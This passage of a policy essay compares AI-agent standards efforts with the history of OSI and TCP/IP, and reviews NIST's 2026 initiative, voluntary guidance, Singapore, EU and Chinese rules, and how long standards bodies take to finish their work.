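ARPA had far more control over its contractors than any government has over AI agents. Still, the comparison suggests that method mattered as well as timing. A mandate is more likely to work if people can already test the technology, the rule covers what they use and not just what they buy, and someone can refuse service to anyone who ignores it. Google and Yahoo's 2024 rules for bulk email met all three conditions.

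Russell also objects to treating OSI only as a warning against early standards, because OSI trained a generation of network engineers. TCP/IP was also hard to improve, even after it succeeded. In 1992 several internet leaders suggested using OSI technology to fix limits in TCP/IP's addressing and routing, and angry engineers removed those leaders. The engineers defined their own replacement, IPv6, in 1996, but by 2013 it carried only about 1% of internet traffic.

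### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST, which issued the *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), the second version of the OSI rule, now leads US work on standards for agents. This time it isn't telling anyone which protocol to buy. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published on 17 February 2026, set out three pillars: helping industry develop standards and keeping the US influential in international standards bodies; encouraging open-source protocols that their own communities maintain; and researching the security and identity of agents.

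NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a program in which NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. The National Science Foundation funds work to make open-source software, including agent protocols, more secure. This approach is closer to ARPA's funding of TCP/IP than to GOSIP, but no one in the initiative can set a deadline like the 1983 one for ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP, because no agency runs the network that agents use.

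NIST began by consulting, issuing its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in January with comments due on 9 March. A separate consultation on identity closed on 2 April, and NIST planned sessions that month with people from finance, health care and education. The security request drew more than 80 substantive responses, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that security worries are holding back the adoption of agents. Respondents wanted the government to explain how to put security measures into practice, help companies share information and promote standards.

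By December, NIST had published several more documents that bear on agents:

- Two blog posts covered identity. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, made the case for strong agent identity in August, and Booth followed with design principles in October.
- In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten practices for preventing and handling incidents.
- NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST plans to update its general guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents.
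- Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published a draft set of common terms for attacks on AI systems and defences against them.

None of these documents binds companies or specifies a message format that an agent and a hotel could both use. The October practices give the most design guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give an agent only the access its task requires, send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway and build a way to stop the agent quickly. They wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though some of the practices may also suit businesses that deploy these agents.

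NIST has yet to publish a more consequential document, its security controls for AI agents. US federal agencies must already use NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to protect their systems. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes plans to adapt the catalogue to AI, with one set of controls for single agents and another for groups of agents. NIST first consulted on these plans in August 2025. Fourteen months later, the project page offered an outline only for predictive AI, which is used for tasks like forecasting and scoring. By then, NIST had renamed the project because a September executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

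### How voluntary guidance gains force

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises businesses to take part early in NIST's consultations, because the agency's voluntary frameworks often influence what government buyers, corporate customers and financial supervisors later expect.

Government purchasing is one way to get a standard adopted, despite what happened with OSI. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary guidance in 2014, and three years later a presidential order required federal agencies to use it. GOSIP's main weakness was that it required agencies to buy products that supported OSI but not to use OSI. A purchasing rule for AI agents could cover both. A government travel office could buy only booking agents that support spending limits and require its staff to keep the limits switched on.

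Private contracts can do the same without government involvement. If a hotel chain's contract requires its software supplier to follow NIST's practices, the supplier breaches the contract by ignoring them. Large customers can demand such terms, but a family-run hotel usually has to accept whatever the supplier offers.

Insurers could require a business to limit what an agent can spend before they cover the agent's mistakes. There is little public evidence that they do this yet. The Box Commons, a small advocacy group, described a wave of insurance exclusions in its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026). An exclusion leaves a business without cover and without guidance on what to fix, so it encourages good design much less than a discount would.

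A court deciding whether a company was negligent asks whether it took reasonable care, and a published standard can help show what that means. Following the rest of the industry isn't always enough. In 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted, even though few owners had fitted their tugs with reliable radios. Some laws reward companies for following guidance. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

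Negligence law probably won't help much when an agent books a holiday badly, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. It matters more when an agent damages equipment or injures someone. A weak standard could also help careless companies defend themselves in court.

### Singapore, the EU and China

Singapore moved slightly earlier than the US. On 22 January, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced guidance for organisations that use agents. The framework applies whether they build or buy the agents, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide.

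Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists the framework's four steps. Organisations should assess the risks and limit the agent's powers, keep people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train users. A hotel chain following this advice might let its agent approve late check-outs but require staff to approve refunds.

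The regulator updated its framework on 20 May, four months after the launch, according to Rahmat Lim's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). One of the main attractions of voluntary guidance is that governments can revise it quickly, but they don't always do so. The US government took 13 years to update its voluntary guidance on DNA screening.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it has no separate category for agents. Its duties depend on what a system does. Since August 2026, developers of systems that deal directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This rule probably covers an agent that phones or emails a hotel receptionist, but not one that fills in a booking form that only software reads, so the hotel may not know whether a person or an agent made the booking.

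Stricter duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. An agent that books hotels wouldn't normally count. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay most of them until December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery and toys until August 2028.

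In China, agents fall under broader rules on generative AI. Since September 2025, online services have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in file metadata. If an agent writes a hotel review, for example, readers can see from the label that AI wrote it, but the hotel can't use the label to find out who sent the agent or what that person authorised.

| Place | Measure | What it means for an agent's design | Position in December 2026 |
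|---|---|---|---|
| US | October 2026 practices | Give it only the access it needs, and be able to stop it quickly | Voluntary |
| Singapore | Agentic AI framework | Limit its powers, and decide which actions need a person's approval | Voluntary |
| EU | AI Act's transparency duty | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Binding since August 2026 |
| EU | AI Act's high-risk duties | Let people oversee it and stop it | Due in December 2027 or August 2028 |
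| China | Labelling rules | Label the content it generates | Binding since September 2025 |

Governments largely agree that a well-designed agent needs limited access and a person who can step in. But the binding rules that already apply to ordinary agents are mostly about disclosure. None of the measures in the table gives a hotel a standard way to check who sent an agent or what it may spend.

### The pace of standards bodies

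The technical standards for such checks are more likely to come from the IETF and the W3C. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working on how agents sign their requests. A W3C community group is discussing WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Google and Microsoft that would let a web page offer functions such as "book a room" directly to an agent in the browser. Community groups can publish proposals but not W3C standards, so WebMCP would have to go through a formal working group to become a standard.

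Flanagan finds less duplication between the two organisations than one might expect. But ISO, the OpenID Foundation, the Linux Foundation and several others are also working on AI standards, and a small company lacks the resources to follow them all.

Standards usually take years. In a random sample of IETF documents approved in 2018, Christian Huitema, a veteran internet engineer, found an average of three years and four months from first draft to publication. The W3C's standard for logging in without a password took a little under three years from its first official draft in 2016. MCP went through five versions in its first 20 months, half the average time for one IETF document. If Web Bot Auth took the IETF average, counting from the May 2025 proposals, it would be finished around September 2028.

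Companies can use a safeguard before its standard is final. Cloudflare and OpenAI already use a draft of Web Bot Auth, and DMARC protected mailboxes for more than a decade before it joined the IETF's Standards Track. But by the time a committee finishes, changing the design may break software that thousands of businesses already use, so the companies that deploy a draft first have a lot of influence over the final standard.

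A slower review might have noticed that MCP's first version had no login rules, but it might also have left developers using several incompatible protocols in the meantime.

### Should industry lead?

Most companies and trade groups that responded to NIST want industry to lead. The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of creating a new system. CCIA (2026), which represents large technology companies, asked for a "deliberate, risk-based approach". The trade group TechNet, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, wants practical guidance that officials develop with industry and revise after real-world testing.

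The main argument for this is expertise, since companies that build and defend agents see new attacks first. Perplexity, the security company CrowdStrike and others told NIST that training a model to refuse malicious instructions isn't enough, and that software outside the model should also enforce fixed limits. Other respondents cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past models' defences more than 90% of the time. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that existing definitions of a security incident don't cover harm caused by an agent that has permission to use the system. Seven months later, NIST, NSA and CISA published a definition of a "control incident" that covers such cases. Officials working alone might have taken longer to notice the gap.

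But companies tend to recommend what they sell. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming system for agents based on domain names. Okta, which sells identity software, wants businesses to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". Both ideas may be good, but neither company is a neutral judge of them. A standard can also favour large companies without anyone intending it. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST not to assume that every developer has the resources of a giant cloud provider, because small developers could be locked out.

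Opening the process to everyone doesn't solve this problem. OSI's meetings were open, and IBM still steered them. Outsiders do join some of the groups where companies discuss agents. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, mentions in its *NIST RFI Response* that it belongs to working groups at the Agentic AI Foundation and the World Economic Forum. But few consumer groups or small hotels can pay someone to attend meetings for three years. Governments could fund their participation, which would cost little compared with the technical work.

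NIST also has its own interests. Its launch statement lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among the initiative's aims, alongside wider adoption. Those aims may fit well with secure agents, but they could make NIST reluctant to recommend a safeguard that slows American companies down. They also give other governments a reason to be wary of standards the initiative supports.

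One compromise is for governments to decide what a safeguard must achieve and for technical bodies to work out how. For example, a legislature could require that a hotel be able to verify an agent's spending limit, and leave the format of the proof to engineers. The EU tried this approach with the AI Act. In 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the technical details for high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed the deadline, and the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed postponing the duties for those systems. The Act allows the Commission to write the specifications itself if standards bodies don't deliver, but the EU chose to wait.
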